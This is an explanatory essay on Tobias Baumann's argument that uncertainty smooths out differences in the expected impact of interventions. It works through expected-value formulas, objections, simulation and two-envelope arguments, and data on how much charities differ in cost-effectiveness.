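# Tobias Baumann's "Uncertainty smooths out differences in impact" and the comparison of causes

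## The essay and the claim it questions

*Uncertainty smooths out differences in impact* is a short essay from July 2017 in which Tobias Baumann, who studies how to reduce suffering, asks how much two ways of doing good can differ in value. He begins with two interventions, A and B. An intervention is any course of action meant to do good, such as a charity's programme or a line of research. Someone has looked into both and thinks it most likely that A will save a billion beings from suffering and B a thousand. Baumann asks whether that person should believe that A is a million times better.

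Baumann answers that they usually should not. People understand the world too poorly to be confident that B's effects are smaller than A's. A credence of only 10% that the two are equally large reduces the expected gap from a factor of a million to about ten.

The question matters most to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. Many of them believe that the best causes and charities do thousands of times as much good as ordinary ones, or far more. Baumann shares many of their aims but doubts that the differences are that large.

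### Author and date

Baumann founded the Center for Reducing Suffering with Magnus Vinding in 2020, according to the entry *Center for Reducing Suffering* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session there, Baumann (2020) described his field as cause prioritisation "from a suffering-focused perspective". He had earlier worked as a quantitative trader at Jane Street Capital, according to the Center's *Team* page, and he wrote *Avoiding the Worst*, a book on s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. His focus on suffering explains why his example counts beings saved from suffering. The argument does not depend on that unit, and readers can substitute lives saved or years of good health.

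Baumann published the essay on his own website, *Cause Prioritization Research*, with the date July 18, 2017 (Baumann 2017). He cross-posted it to the blog of the Foundational Research Institute, a group founded in 2013 that researched future suffering. The blog had launched a month earlier, on June 19, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. In *Launching the FRI blog*, Daniel described it as a place for research notes, some of which would assume more prior knowledge than the articles on the institute's main site. Baumann's essay fits this description, since it is a few pages long with six footnotes and refers to simulations and correlated decisions without explaining them.

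Baumann's own site and the Center on Long-Term Risk's archive both date the essay to July 2017. The date is easy to get wrong because the copy on the Center's site is undated and bears a name the institute adopted only in March 2020 (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020).

### The terms of the comparison

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A billion is 10^9 and a thousand is 10^3, so the two guesses about A and B are six orders of magnitude apart.

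In a footnote, Baumann defines a "best guess" as the mode of a probability distribution, which is the single most likely value. The probabilities are credences, a person's degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Credences need not be frequencies, so a person can assign a probability to an intervention's success even though nobody can repeat the far future and count how often it succeeds.

Expected impact is a different quantity from the best guess. To find it, one multiplies each possible effect by its probability and adds up the results:

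expected impact = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + …

where each x is a possible effect and each p its probability. The two measures can even rank interventions in opposite orders. Suppose that a vaccine project has a 99% chance of coming to nothing and a 1% chance of saving a million lives, while a clinic is practically certain to save a thousand. The best guess is zero for the project and a thousand for the clinic. But the project's expected impact is 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000 lives, ten times the clinic's. An unlikely outcome that hardly registers in the best guess can supply nearly all of the expected value.

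Baumann's question starts from best guesses, but his answer is about expected impact, and much of the answer's surprise comes from that change of measure. If the billion and the thousand had been expected values, they would already have included all the uncertainty, and A would have been a million times better in expectation by definition. His argument is therefore a warning against dividing the most likely figure for one option by the most likely figure for the other and treating the result as a ratio of expected impacts.

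The argument differs in this respect from an older warning that Baumann cites. GiveWell (2011), an organisation that evaluates charities, was concerned with estimates that are already presented as expected values. It argued that it is a mistake to rely on rough estimates of this kind without preferring better-grounded ones. It proposed a Bayesian adjustment, which moves an estimate towards what one would have believed before making it, and moves it further the less reliable the estimate is. Baumann also mentions the optimizer's curse. When someone picks the option with the highest of many noisy estimates, error probably accounts for part of its lead, and its true value will tend to be lower than estimated. Both are reasons to distrust a large estimate for A, whereas Baumann's own argument raises the estimate for B and leaves A's unchanged.

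All of this concerns impact ex ante, judged by what people can know before they act. Impact ex post, judged by what happened, can be very different. Brian Tomasik, who writes essays on reducing suffering and whose work Baumann draws on, illustrates the difference in *Why Charities Usually Don't Differ Astronomically in Expected Cost-Effectiveness*. He imagines charities that spend their money on lottery tickets. Afterwards the winners will have done a million times better than the losers, but beforehand no donor could have told them apart and every ticket was worth the same.

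Tomasik uses "expected value" to mean the ex ante estimate that someone would reach after studying a charity and its effects for many years, not a novice's first impression. He also compares only marginal impact, the difference that one donor's additional dollars make. He grants that keeping the lights on in the White House may be worth thousands of times more per dollar than most charity, but notes that somebody already pays for it.

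The distinction between ex ante and ex post also matters for the term "heavy-tailed", which recurs throughout this debate. A distribution is heavy-tailed if a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Donations are heavy-tailed, unlike human height, where one very tall person barely changes the total for a crowd. Daniel (2020), in *Collection of existing material on 'impact being heavy-tailed'*, cites records from Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge to give part of their income, in which fewer than 1% of donors gave half of the recorded money.

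Mathematicians have several definitions of a heavy tail, and they do not all pick out the same distributions. One that Daniel lists, the "catastrophe principle", captures the idea well. It compares the probability that the sum of n independent draws exceeds a threshold x with the probability that the largest draw alone exceeds x. If the ratio of the two probabilities approaches 1 as x grows, the distribution is heavy-tailed in this sense. An enormous total is then almost always due to one enormous draw. Daniel thinks the differences between the definitions hardly matter for most questions about doing good, and that a weak definition is enough.

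However, a heavy tail among results does not show how much of the variation anyone could have foreseen. Lottery winnings are very uneven, even though every ticket has the same chance of winning. A donor who hears that a few charities do most of the good may still be unable to identify them in advance. Baumann's argument depends on whether donors can do this, and with what confidence.

### The belief in astronomical differences

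According to the EA Forum's *Distribution of cost-effectiveness*, the distribution is heavy-tailed and "some causes are thousands of times more cost-effective than others". The entry attributes this partly to global inequality, because many people suffer from problems that a little money would solve. In its example, one charity spends $20 a person on surgery to prevent blindness in a developing country, while another spends $40,000 a person to provide guide dogs in the United States. The cost of one guide dog would pay for 2,000 operations, and each operation prevents blindness, while a dog only helps its owner live with it.

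Tomasik had come across the same view as a slogan, that charities differ "by thousands of times". He suspected that it was partly a marketing pitch but also a sincere belief. Occasionally he came across a far bolder claim, that shaping the far future matters 10^30 times more than working on today's problems. He wrote that this claim came from naively comparing the number of lives that exist now with the number that might exist later. A future with 10^30 times today's population would have roughly 10^40 people.

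The two claims are similar in form but have little else in common. The thousandfold figure is based on prices and medical results, which people can check, whereas the figure of 10^30 is based on a count of people who may never exist and an unstated assumption that work on present problems doesn't affect them. Tomasik thought hundredfold differences possible, was more sceptical of differences in the thousands, and called 10^30 "almost impossible". Someone could consistently accept the guide-dog comparison and reject the 10^30 claim, and a good argument against one need not weaken the other much.

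Some defenders of large gaps say explicitly that they mean gaps in expectation, not just in results. *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014), a blog post that takes its cue from Tomasik, treats a charity's total impact as its direct impact D multiplied by a factor F for flow-through effects, the indirect effects beyond the result it aims at. The expected total is then E[D] × E[F], so a charity with a thousand times the expected direct impact also has a thousand times the expected total impact. The post derives this formula from the linearity of expectation, but that rule covers sums, not products. The formula holds if D and F are uncorrelated, and the conclusion also requires the average F to be about the same for both charities. These are substantial assumptions, but the post does address the ex ante question directly, which a table of past results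 would not.

Whether the factor is ten or a thousand matters because it determines how much more good a donor can do by choosing well. If the best charity does twice as much good per dollar as an ordinary one, a donor who moves a $100 gift from the ordinary charity to the best one adds as much good as a second $100 gift to the ordinary charity would. If the factor is a thousand, the same move adds as much good as giving the ordinary charity an extra $99,900. Few people could ever give that much more, but anyone can choose a different charity. With a factor that large, the choice of recipient matters far more than anything else about the gift, including its size and the sacrifice behind it.

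The same reasoning applies one level up, to whole fields of effort. Cause prioritization compares problem areas, such as global health, the treatment of animals or the long-term future, to decide where effort does the most good. Governments and philanthropists already spend large sums on doing good, and the EA Forum's *Cause prioritization* entry holds that how they use the money can matter even more than how much they spend. *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* calls promoting this idea the most valuable thing effective altruism has done. It credits the underlying argument to the researcher Paul Christiano, whose first premise was that theory and observation both suggest some causes have far more impact than others. The larger these differences are, the more a year of research into priorities can achieve, and the more good a person forgoes by working on whatever problem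 is nearest.

### What Baumann leaves open

Baumann's argument is compatible with astronomical differences in impact, and he does not deny that they exist. "The map is not the territory," he writes. The impacts of A and B may really differ by many orders of magnitude, but a person who does not know which is greater, or by how much, should still expect a modest gap. If historians in some distant century established that A had helped a billion beings and B only a thousand, that would not refute him, but it would count against him if people could have known this beforehand with great confidence.

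Baumann also calls the idea a heuristic rather than a proof. He expects it to work for a fairly broad class of interventions, but says it may fail when comparing AI safety research with playing video games. The heuristic is for choosing between serious candidates, each with some plausible route to very large effects.

Finally, he restricts the argument to factual uncertainty, meaning doubt about how the world is and what an action will cause. Moral uncertainty is doubt about what matters, for instance how much relieving pain counts against creating happiness. Baumann thinks his idea may also apply to moral uncertainty, depending on how one reasons about it. The two kinds overlap in one of his own open questions, which beings are morally relevant, where the candidates include insects and even electrons. Whether an insect feels anything may be a question of fact, but how much its feelings should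 count is at least partly a moral one. Someone unsure about both needs a common scale before adding up the expected values. Tomasik limits his own case in a similar way. He assumes a single moral framework throughout and notes that comparing across frameworks would require an exchange rate between them.

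## The calculation and the conditions it needs

Baumann gives the arithmetic for his example in a footnote. He holds A's effect at a billion beings and works out B's expected impact as

10% × 1,000,000,000 + 90% × 1,000 = 100,000,900

so that A's lead is just under a factor of ten. The thousand beings in the best guess for B contribute only 900 to this total, less than a thousandth of one per cent.

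The result generalises easily. Let H be the huge effect, s the small one, and p the credence that B has the huge effect as well. Then

expected gap = H / (pH + (1 − p)s)

When pH is much larger than s, the small effect barely changes the result, H cancels, and the gap is about 1/p, so Baumann can replace the billion with 10^50 and still get a factor of ten. The table keeps the best guess for B at 1,000 and varies the rest.

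| Credence that B matches A | Expected gap if A = 10^9 | Expected gap if A = 10^50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,000 |
| one in a million | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10^-47 | 1,000,000 | 5 × 10^46 |
| zero | 1,000,000 | 10^47 |

To keep the full gap of 10^47, a person needs a credence well below 10^-47, since a credence of 10^-47 would halve the gap. That is roughly the chance of drawing one of a thousand marked atoms at random from the whole Earth. It is hard to see what evidence about an intervention could justify so much confidence. Baumann's rule of thumb is that a claim of many orders of magnitude requires at least 99% confidence that nothing could overturn it. Under the formula, larger claims require more confidence, with a thousandfold gap requiring about 99.9%.

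The ranking does not change, however. A's lead, counted in beings, falls from 999,999,000 to 899,999,100, which is nine-tenths of what it was. Someone with one sum of money to put into either A or B should still choose A. The smaller ratio matters when the options differ in size, for instance when a person's skills would let them do twenty times as much of B with the same effort. B is then the better choice if the ratio is ten, but far worse if it is a million.

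Baumann calls the assumption of equal magnitudes the crux of his argument. B need not match A exactly, but any shortfall in B's impact widens the expected gap proportionally. If B spares ten million beings in the 10% scenario instead of a billion, the expected gap is a factor of about 1,000. If B spares ten billion, the gap disappears.

### Doubts about A

Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of the essay, pointed out that the example could run the other way. Suppose B is certain to help 1,000 beings, while A might help either 1,000 or 10^50. A credence of 10% in the larger number gives A an expected impact of 10^49, which is 10^46 times B's. If the best guess for A was also 1,000, uncertainty has created an enormous difference between A and B instead of smoothing one out.

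Baumann accepts this as a reasonable objection, but replies that it works only if people are certain that B cannot also affect the astronomical number, and he questions why anyone would be certain of that. If B also has some chance of the huge effect, most of the difference between A and B disappears.

A single formula covers both positions, although the essay does not contain it. Let pA and pB be the credences that A and B respectively have the huge effect. As long as both chances are large enough for that effect to dominate the sums,

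expected gap ≈ pA / pB

In Baumann's example, pA is 100% and pB is 10%, a gap of a factor of ten. The gap is the same at 50% and 5%. But if pA is 10% and pB is one in ten million, the gap is a factor of a million. So Baumann is wrong to require certainty that B lacks the huge effect. Daniel's objection requires only that the credence in that effect be many orders of magnitude lower for B than for A.

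How far apart the two credences should be is a matter of judgment. In Baumann's favour, people who have studied A for years may never have thought about B's remote effects, and an effect isn't improbable just because nobody has looked for it. Against him, A's supporters usually chose it because it is meant to produce the huge effect, and an action meant to produce an effect should do so more often than one that isn't. It might do so ten times or a thousand times as often. A factor of a billion would be harder to justify, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

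### Which doubts raise B

Baumann defends a non-negligible credence that B has a huge effect by pointing to how little people understand about fundamental questions. In cosmology, he asks whether there is a multiverse and why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations in so large a universe (the Fermi paradox). In epistemology, he asks how to handle Pascalian reasoning, which gives great weight to unlikely hypotheses with enormous stakes. He also asks which beings are conscious and whether people's actions correlate with those of others. He does not derive the 10% from any of these questions, and not all of them favour B.

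Some uncertainties multiply the impact of every option by the same factor. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all effects count a million times more than they seem to. The expected multiplier is about 100,000, which raises A's impact from a billion to 10^14 and B's from a thousand to 10^8. A's impact is still a million times B's. *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* gives a formula for flow-through effects that preserves large gaps for the same reason. A multiverse may also leave the ratio unchanged, because if countless copies of a donor all make the same choice, both A and B do more good than they appear to.

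Other doubts reduce A's expected impact, but by surprisingly little. For example, civilisations may tend to die out before they spread through space, which is one possible explanation of the Fermi paradox and would count against any intervention aimed at a vast future. But even a 90% chance that A achieves nothing only divides its expected impact by ten, so a millionfold gap becomes a 100,000-fold gap. The gap narrows far more if there is a 10% chance that B achieves as much as A.

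Counting insects as conscious would not change how interventions compare if each one affected insects in proportion to the people it helped, because every impact would be multiplied by the same factor. But some interventions affect insects and little else. One of Tomasik's examples is converting lawns to gravel so that fewer bugs live and suffer there. Someone who ignores insects will rate this at almost nothing, while a 10% credence that insects matter raises its value enormously relative to a programme that helps only people.

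Tomasik illustrates correlated decisions with an example he calls unrealistic. One action shapes how advanced AI takes off and so reduces expected future suffering by 10^-20 per cent. A second relieves suffering today and has a negligible direct effect on the total. But 10^40 future people make decisions by procedures that partly resemble the donor's, so the choice to help now implies a tiny difference in their choices. This reduces total suffering by 10^-19 per cent, which makes the second action ten times better than the first. Tomasik adds that the implied choices might just as well be worse ones, and that the matter has not been studied much. Choosing the first action is also correlated with other people's decisions, so correlation favours the second only if its correlations do more good than the first's.

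Tomasik works out a more definite mechanism in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016). Advanced civilisations may run many computer simulations of planets like the present Earth, and most of these simulations would probably be short. People who relieve suffering now would then do so in every copy of Earth at once. People who try to shape the far future would succeed only where there is a far future, which is to say mainly on the original. In simplified form, the advantage of far-future work over short-term help is

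T × D / (E/N + F)

T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future digital experience, which may be more intense and easier to control than experience today. Tomasik sets it at 10^4. D is a discount of 10^-3 for the difficulty of steering distant events. E/N is the ratio of near-term sentience on Earth to all the sentience a civilisation creates later, and might be 10^-30 or less. F is the share of that later sentience found in simulations of planets at Earth's present stage.

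If F is zero and E/N is 10^-30, far-future work comes out 10^31 times better. Tomasik's estimate of one in a million for F alone reduces that advantage to 10^7. A person who is unsure whether such simulations exist should divide this figure, very roughly, by their credence that they do. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, which is about a slightly different hypothesis, reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has put the probability that we live in a simulation at around 20%. A credence of 20% would make the advantage 5 × 10^7, and a credence of 1% would make it 10^9.

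This is the strongest support for Baumann's list from a worked-out case, but it is only partial. The mechanism raises B relative to A and removes more than twenty orders of magnitude from the gap between them. A factor of ten million or more remains, because simulated copies greatly increase the impact of short-term help but don't make it equal to that of far-future work. Tomasik acknowledges that the inputs are guesses. He thinks F could be close to 100% or below 10^-15, and with his other numbers unchanged, the advantage of far-future work would range from about ten to more than 10^16.

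Pascalian reasoning differs from the other items on the list because it concerns how to assign credences. Baumann mentions one possible answer, the leverage penalty, which goes back to a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson. If the fate of N people depends on a single decision, very few of them can be the one who makes it. The prior chance of being in a position to help N people should therefore be about k/N, for some constant k. If k is 1,000, the chance that B helps 10^50 beings is 10^-47, which is the threshold at which B's hidden effects stop mattering. But the same penalty applies to A, and reduces its expected impact to about 1,000 as well. A large gap remains only if A's supporters have evidence of its leverage strong enough to overcome the penalty and B's supporters have no such evidence. Baumann says it is sometimes unclear how to apply the penalty, and the gap between A and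 B depends on how one applies it.

### Where the heuristic fails

So far, B's hidden effects have all been good. Baumann notes that an intervention's expected impact can be close to zero if nobody knows whether it reduces or increases suffering. If B has a 10% chance of sparing a billion beings, a 10% chance of making a billion more suffer, and an 80% chance of sparing the usual thousand, its expected impact is 800. A is then 1.25 million times better, a wider gap than between the best guesses. The p in the formula must therefore be a net credence, the chance of a huge benefit minus the chance of an equally huge harm.

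This is a more serious problem than Baumann suggests. He treats it as a quirk of dividing by a number near zero, but most of the questions on his list give reasons to expect large effects and no reason to expect good ones. Simulated copies are an exception, since a good deed remains good when many copies of a person perform it. Tomasik argues that expected values rarely stay at zero once people study them, because the considerations for and against are unlikely to cancel exactly. He grants that this gives donors no reason to favour a charity with an expected value of zero in advance, since study is as likely to reveal harm as benefit.

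A faces the same problem if it aims at the distant future. On many long-term questions, Tomasik is about 53% confident that an action will help rather than harm, for a net credence of 6%. For a short-term effort to reduce wild-animal populations, he finds 75% plausible, for a net credence of 50%. Uncertainty about sign therefore reduces the expected impact of far-future work by about one order of magnitude relative to the short-term effort.

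Baumann also exempts cases where people are unsure which hypothesis is true but confident about what each would imply. Someone may have no idea whether there is a multiverse containing many copies of them, but still be sure that they have far more impact if there is. The size of the difference follows from the hypotheses, so there is no 10% chance that it vanishes.

When Baumann compares AI safety work with video games, the heuristic fails because pB is tiny. He adds in jest that this might differ for someone in a solipsist simulation, where only one mind is real, or for a Boltzmann brain, a mind that random fluctuations have assembled for a moment. Even these possibilities would not make the two activities comparable in expected impact, because they would make safety research useless without making games enormously valuable. A 10% credence in them would reduce the research's expected impact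 by only a tenth.

### The two envelopes problem

In another footnote, Baumann warns of trouble when either of A and B could be astronomically better than the other. Suppose that B is equally likely to do 1,000 times as much good as A or a thousandth as much. Measured in units of A, B's expected value is 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about 500. But A is also equally likely to do 1,000 times as much good as B or a thousandth as much, so A's expected value in units of B is also about 500, and each option seems about 500 times as good as the other.

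This is a version of the two envelopes problem, in which one envelope holds twice as much money as the other and a similar calculation seems to show that the holder of either envelope should swap. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, traces one form of the mistake to the unit of measurement. The calculation uses the amount in envelope A as its unit, but that amount varies between the possible cases. The choice should depend on the ratio of B's average to A's average, rather than the average of the ratio B/A.

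Counting beings shows how much difference this makes. All three situations below fit the description of A and B.

| What the person knows | Expected impact of A | Expected impact of B |
|---|---|---|
| A helps 1,000; B helps 1,000,000 or 1 | 1,000 | 500,000.5 |
| B helps 1,000; A helps 1,000,000 or 1 | 500,000.5 | 1,000 |
| One helps 1,000 and the other 1, with even odds on which | 500.5 | 500.5 |

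B is 500 times better in one situation, A is 500 times better in another, and they are equal in the last. Ackermans considers a changeable unit safe if its expected size is the same in each of the cases being compared. The combined total of A and B meets this condition in the bottom row, where it is always 1,001, and each option's expected share of it is correctly one half.

Baumann's original calculation passes the test, because he counts beings and holds A at a billion throughout. But his conclusion depends on that choice more than the essay makes clear. Suppose someone knows only that A is probably a million times better than B, with a 10% chance that they are equal. If A is a billion in both cases, its expected impact is about ten times B's. If instead B is a thousand in both cases, A's expected impact is 900,000,100, about 900,000 times B's. The chance that they are equal greatly narrows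 the gap only if they would be equal because B is large, not because A is small. This is Daniel's objection in another form.

The disagreement over simulations has the same structure. Tomasik reports an argument for far-future work: there is some chance we are not in a simulation, and in that case far-future work would have an astronomical impact, which short-term help never could. He replies that this may be right for people who think of themselves as a single copy, since for them the value of short-term help is fixed and the value of far-future work depends on whether they are in a simulation. He says people who think of themselves as choosing for all their copies should instead hold the value of far-future work fixed and let the value of short-term help grow with the number of simulations. Even when the credences are identical, nearly the whole gap in impact between the two kinds of work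 can remain on the first view while most of it disappears on the second.

When the uncertainty is factual, more information settles which quantity varies, but moral uncertainty is harder. Someone might give equal odds to two moral views, one on which an insect's pain counts as much as a person's and one on which it counts a millionth as much. If the person's pain is the unit, the insect's is worth about half a unit on average, but if the insect's pain is the unit, the person's is worth about 500,000 units. If the doubt were about how much insects feel, human pain would be a reasonable fixed point, since people know it at first hand. But if the doubt is about how much a given feeling ought to count, no further fact about insects determines which value stays the same across the two views. Someone therefore has to choose the unit before a 10% credence that B matters as much as A can be turned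 into a tenfold gap. Baumann refers readers to Tomasik's work on this problem.

### Small chances of large effects

Baumann uses his heuristic to cast doubt on Pascalian reasoning, yet almost all of B's expected impact comes from an unlikely scenario with very high stakes. The essay does not address whether this makes his own argument Pascalian. At a credence of 10% it mostly does not, since people routinely insure against much less likely events. But the same arithmetic works at a credence of one in a million, where it still cuts a gap of 10^47 to a million, and at that credence the case for B is as Pascalian as any that could be made for its rivals.

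That need not be a mistake if the aim is to answer someone who already reasons this way. A person who favours A because of a small chance of affecting 10^50 beings can hardly dismiss B's small chance of doing the same. The reply is weaker against people who ignore very small chances. Suppose they ignore anything below one in a million, and that A has a one in 100,000 chance of helping 10^50 beings while B has a one in ten million chance. A's ordinary expected impact is 100 times B's. With the cutoff, A's expected impact stays at 10^45 while B's falls back to 1,000, so a rule meant to guard against Pascalian reasoning restores A's astronomical lead, now a factor of 10^42.

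GiveWell's proposed Bayesian adjustment can work against Baumann's heuristic in a similar way. The evidence that B might help a billion beings is usually weaker than the evidence that A will, so a consistent adjustment would reduce the billion estimated for B more than the billion estimated for A and widen the gap that the speculation had narrowed.

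## Whether charities differ by orders of magnitude

The interventions compared so far are hypothetical. For real charities, Baumann refers readers to Tomasik, whose essay looks at what charities do besides pursue their main aim. Tomasik considers charities that most people would reasonably think important, perhaps the better half of registered American nonprofits. He suspects that many of them differ in expected cost-effectiveness by at most 10 to 100 times, and probably by less than five times within a single field.

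### Side effects, other donors and movement between causes

Tomasik starts with flow-through effects. Suppose charity A does 1,000 units of good per dollar on its main measure and charity B does 1. On three other measures, A scores 10, 40 and −20, while B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. A's total is 1,030 and B's is 7, so the ratio falls from 1,000 to 147. The gap narrows for Baumann's reason, that the weaker option does more than it seems to. Side effects add only 3% to A's main score but raise B's from 1 to 7. They could also widen the gap. If B's side effects had come to −0.9 instead of +6, its total would be 0.1 and A would do 10,300 times as much good.

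Other donors also narrow the gap, because an outstanding charity should be able to raise money from many people, so one person's gift may only replace money that others would have given. Childhood vaccination, for example, was one of the most cost-effective programmes in the data Benjamin Todd collected in 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), but the Gates Foundation and international aid agencies already fund nearly all of it. Tomasik admits that donors compete far less efficiently than investors, especially when their values differ. Someone devoted to an art gallery will not switch to peace research just because peace research is short of money. The argument is therefore weakest for causes that few people care about, such as the far future or insect suffering, and Tomasik finds claims of extraordinary effectiveness slightly more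 plausible there.

People also move between causes. If 5% of the people a campaign recruits to cause W later move to cause X, recruiting someone to W should be worth about 5% as much as recruiting someone to X, even if work on W achieves nothing itself. That limits the gap to a factor of about 20, but only for recruitment, and only if a dollar recruits as many people to W as to X. A charity that spends its money on surgery may recruit hardly anyone.

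The same arithmetic applies to harm. Homeopaths Without Borders provides treatments that have no medical effect. If 5% of its donors would otherwise have given to Oxfam or UNICEF, then on Tomasik's assumptions about fundraising, a dollar given to it does about 5% as much harm as a dollar given to those charities does good. In a comment eight years after writing the essay, Tomasik stressed that he makes no claim about whether a charity's impact is positive or negative, and that he expects many charities to do net harm. So even if the effects of two charities are within a factor of 100 in size, only one of them may be worth funding.

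Correlated decisions add further hidden effects. More generally, Tomasik points out that if a charity has N independent side effects, each with a standard deviation of σ, their sum has a standard deviation of σ√N. The more side effects there are, the less likely the true total is to be very close to zero, and so the less likely an enormous ratio between two charities is.

However, this alone does not change a choice someone has to make now, because study is as likely to reveal harm as benefit. In Tomasik's example, charity X has an expected value of zero and charity Y one of 1,000. Study might move X to 50 or −50. Y would then be only 20 times as large in absolute terms, but it is still the better choice today. Tomasik adds that if charities could only do good, more variance would automatically mean a higher expected value. This applies to Baumann's example, in which B never harms anyone.

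### Adding and multiplying

Ben West's 2014 post *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude*, which multiplies direct impact by a factor for flow-through effects, was a reply to Tomasik. It begins with the sizes of cities. A city that grows by 10% one year and 5% the next, then shrinks by 2%, has changed by a factor of 1.10 × 1.05 × 0.98. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and sums of many independent random quantities tend towards a normal distribution, or bell curve. The logarithm of a city's population is therefore roughly normal, so city populations are roughly log-normal, with many small cities and a few enormous ones.

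West thinks that a charity's strengths multiply in the same way. Good logistics make everything else a charity does more effective, and skill at raising money or reaching more people may do the same. He simulated charities with ten traits, each drawn at random between 0 and 10. The totals clustered around 50 when he added the traits, but the charities differed by many orders of magnitude when he multiplied them, even though the traits were independent of one another.

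There are reasons to be careful with this model. Daniel's collection cites Lyon (2014), who argues that the central limit theorem does not explain why normal distributions are so common. The same objection applies to log-normal distributions. Todd, replying to comments on *Data on how much solutions differ in effectiveness*, points out that each extra multiplier also adds a chance that the project does not work at all.

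In the comments on West's post, Tomasik accepted that abilities multiply together and that some people have hundreds of times the impact of others, but he argued that funders should already have noticed such people. West doubted that donors are efficient even to within two orders of magnitude, since he had thought at length about where to give and still did not know. Tomasik answered that a few well-informed people near each charity are enough, and that they might pass up gains of tens or hundreds of times but not astronomical ones.

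They also disagreed about effects on the world, which Tomasik thinks add up instead of multiplying. Let goodness be peace times philosophical progress, G = P × Q. A charity that raises P by a small amount p and Q by a small amount q increases goodness by

pQ + qP + pq

If P and Q are both 1 and the charity raises each by a millionth, the first two terms add up to two millionths and the last term, the interaction, is a millionth of a millionth. The interaction is negligible because no charity can double the amount of peace in the world.

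West accepted this for the sake of argument, but argued that side effects still grow with the direct effect, as his formula assumes, so twice as many bednets should lead to twice as many extra years of schooling. Tomasik replied that training, research and publicity do not differ a thousandfold between international health charities.

Both can be right, because they describe different side effects. Gains in schooling depend on how many children escape malaria, while staff training and publicity depend more on how much a charity spends. Suppose two charities do 1,000 and 1 units of direct good per dollar, and schooling and similar effects add 50% to each. Suppose also that every dollar spent in the field adds 5 units through training and publicity. The totals are then 1,505 and 6.5, a ratio of about 230. The ratio depends mainly on how large those 5 units are relative to the weaker charity's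 direct effect, which neither West nor Tomasik measured.

### What the data show

The best-known figures come from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a 2006 report that compared 107 health interventions. It measured benefit in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), and averting one DALY amounts to adding a year of healthy life. According to 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord found in 2013 that the best of these interventions were around 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst and 50 times as cost-effective as the median. Carrying out the top 20% would do about 80% as much good as carrying out all of them.

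Todd checked whether other collections of studies follow the same pattern. The table compares the average of the top 2.5% of interventions in each collection with the median and the mean.

| Collection | Top 2.5% ÷ median | Top 2.5% ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|
| Health in poor countries (DCP2) | 52 | 11 |
| Health in poor countries (DCP3, the third edition) | 38 | 10 |
| Public health in the UK | 120 | 15 |
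| US social programmes with positive returns | 68 | 16 |
| Education in low- and middle-income countries | 220 | 20 |
| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | 18 | 8 |
| Education in the UK | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The mean is usually the fairer comparison, because it is what a donor who picked at random would get on average. The factor of 10,000 compares the best programme with the worst, and one can make that ratio as large as one likes by finding a programme that achieves almost nothing. In *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness* (2020), Caviola and colleagues asked experts how much more cost-effective the best global poverty charity is than the average one. The median answer was 100, a larger gap than the means suggest. Todd suggests that many of the experts took "average" to mean the median, or were thinking of past results.

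Michael Dickens's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* fits a Pareto distribution to the cost-effectiveness of 93 interventions from DCP3. In a Pareto distribution, large values become rarer at a rate set by an exponent. Dickens got an exponent of 1.11, which means that, far enough up the scale, interventions ten times as cost-effective are about 13 times as rare. The fit was good, but a log-normal distribution fitted just as well, and a commenter objected that this undercuts the title. The two distributions differ mainly in the extreme tail, where 93 data points give little information.

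Dickens also simulated errors in the estimates. If the estimates are typically off by about 50%, a true exponent of 1.15 would look like 1.11, which hardly matters. If they are off by about 100%, the true exponent could be 1.8, and interventions ten times as good would be 63 times as rare. So errors may explain much of the measured tail's thickness.

There is good reason to suspect large errors. Todd cites the economist Eva Vivalt, who found that a new study's result typically differs by almost 100% from the average of earlier studies of similar programmes. Malaria bednets allow a more direct check. DCP2 estimated that they avert 90 DALYs per $1,000, but Todd converts GiveWell's 2022 figure for the Against Malaria Foundation into about 6, a fifteenth as many. He attributes most of the fall to errors in the original estimate and some to donors having used up the best opportunities. He does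 not know how far the same scrutiny would lower the figure for the median programme, so the fall does not show how much the ratio between bednets and the median programme has shrunk.

Giving What We Can, in *A discussion of the data on cost-effectiveness comparisons*, accepts that such findings cast doubt on the exact figures, but thinks the distribution is wide enough to remain heavy-tailed. That seems right, though a heavy-tailed distribution can still offer a donor only modest gains. Todd guesses that the best 2.5% of measurable interventions in a field are really 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, and more likely near the bottom of that range. Including work that nobody can measure in advance might widen the gap by another factor of 2 to 10.

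### Harm and shared credit

These ratios mostly leave out harmful programmes. In *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea define the "Heavy Tail Hypothesis" as the claim that the best opportunities do orders of magnitude more good than average ones and account for much of the total. They argue that the usual reasons for believing this are also reasons to expect a heavy tail of harm, in which the worst interventions do orders of magnitude more damage than moderately harmful ones. The American social programmes fit this pattern, since about 19% made people worse off and the worst 2.5% of those did 18 times as much damage as the average harmful one. Avoiding disasters may then matter as much as finding the best charity, and a donor who considers only the size of a programme's effects could choose a very harmful one.

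In *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution*, Sarah Weiler (2024) questioned whether impact can be attributed to single actions. A polio vaccine saves lives only if governments distribute it and parents accept it, so she thought it wrong to credit its inventors with every life saved. She suspected that if everyone who contributed received a share of the credit, nobody's impact would be orders of magnitude greater than everyone else's.

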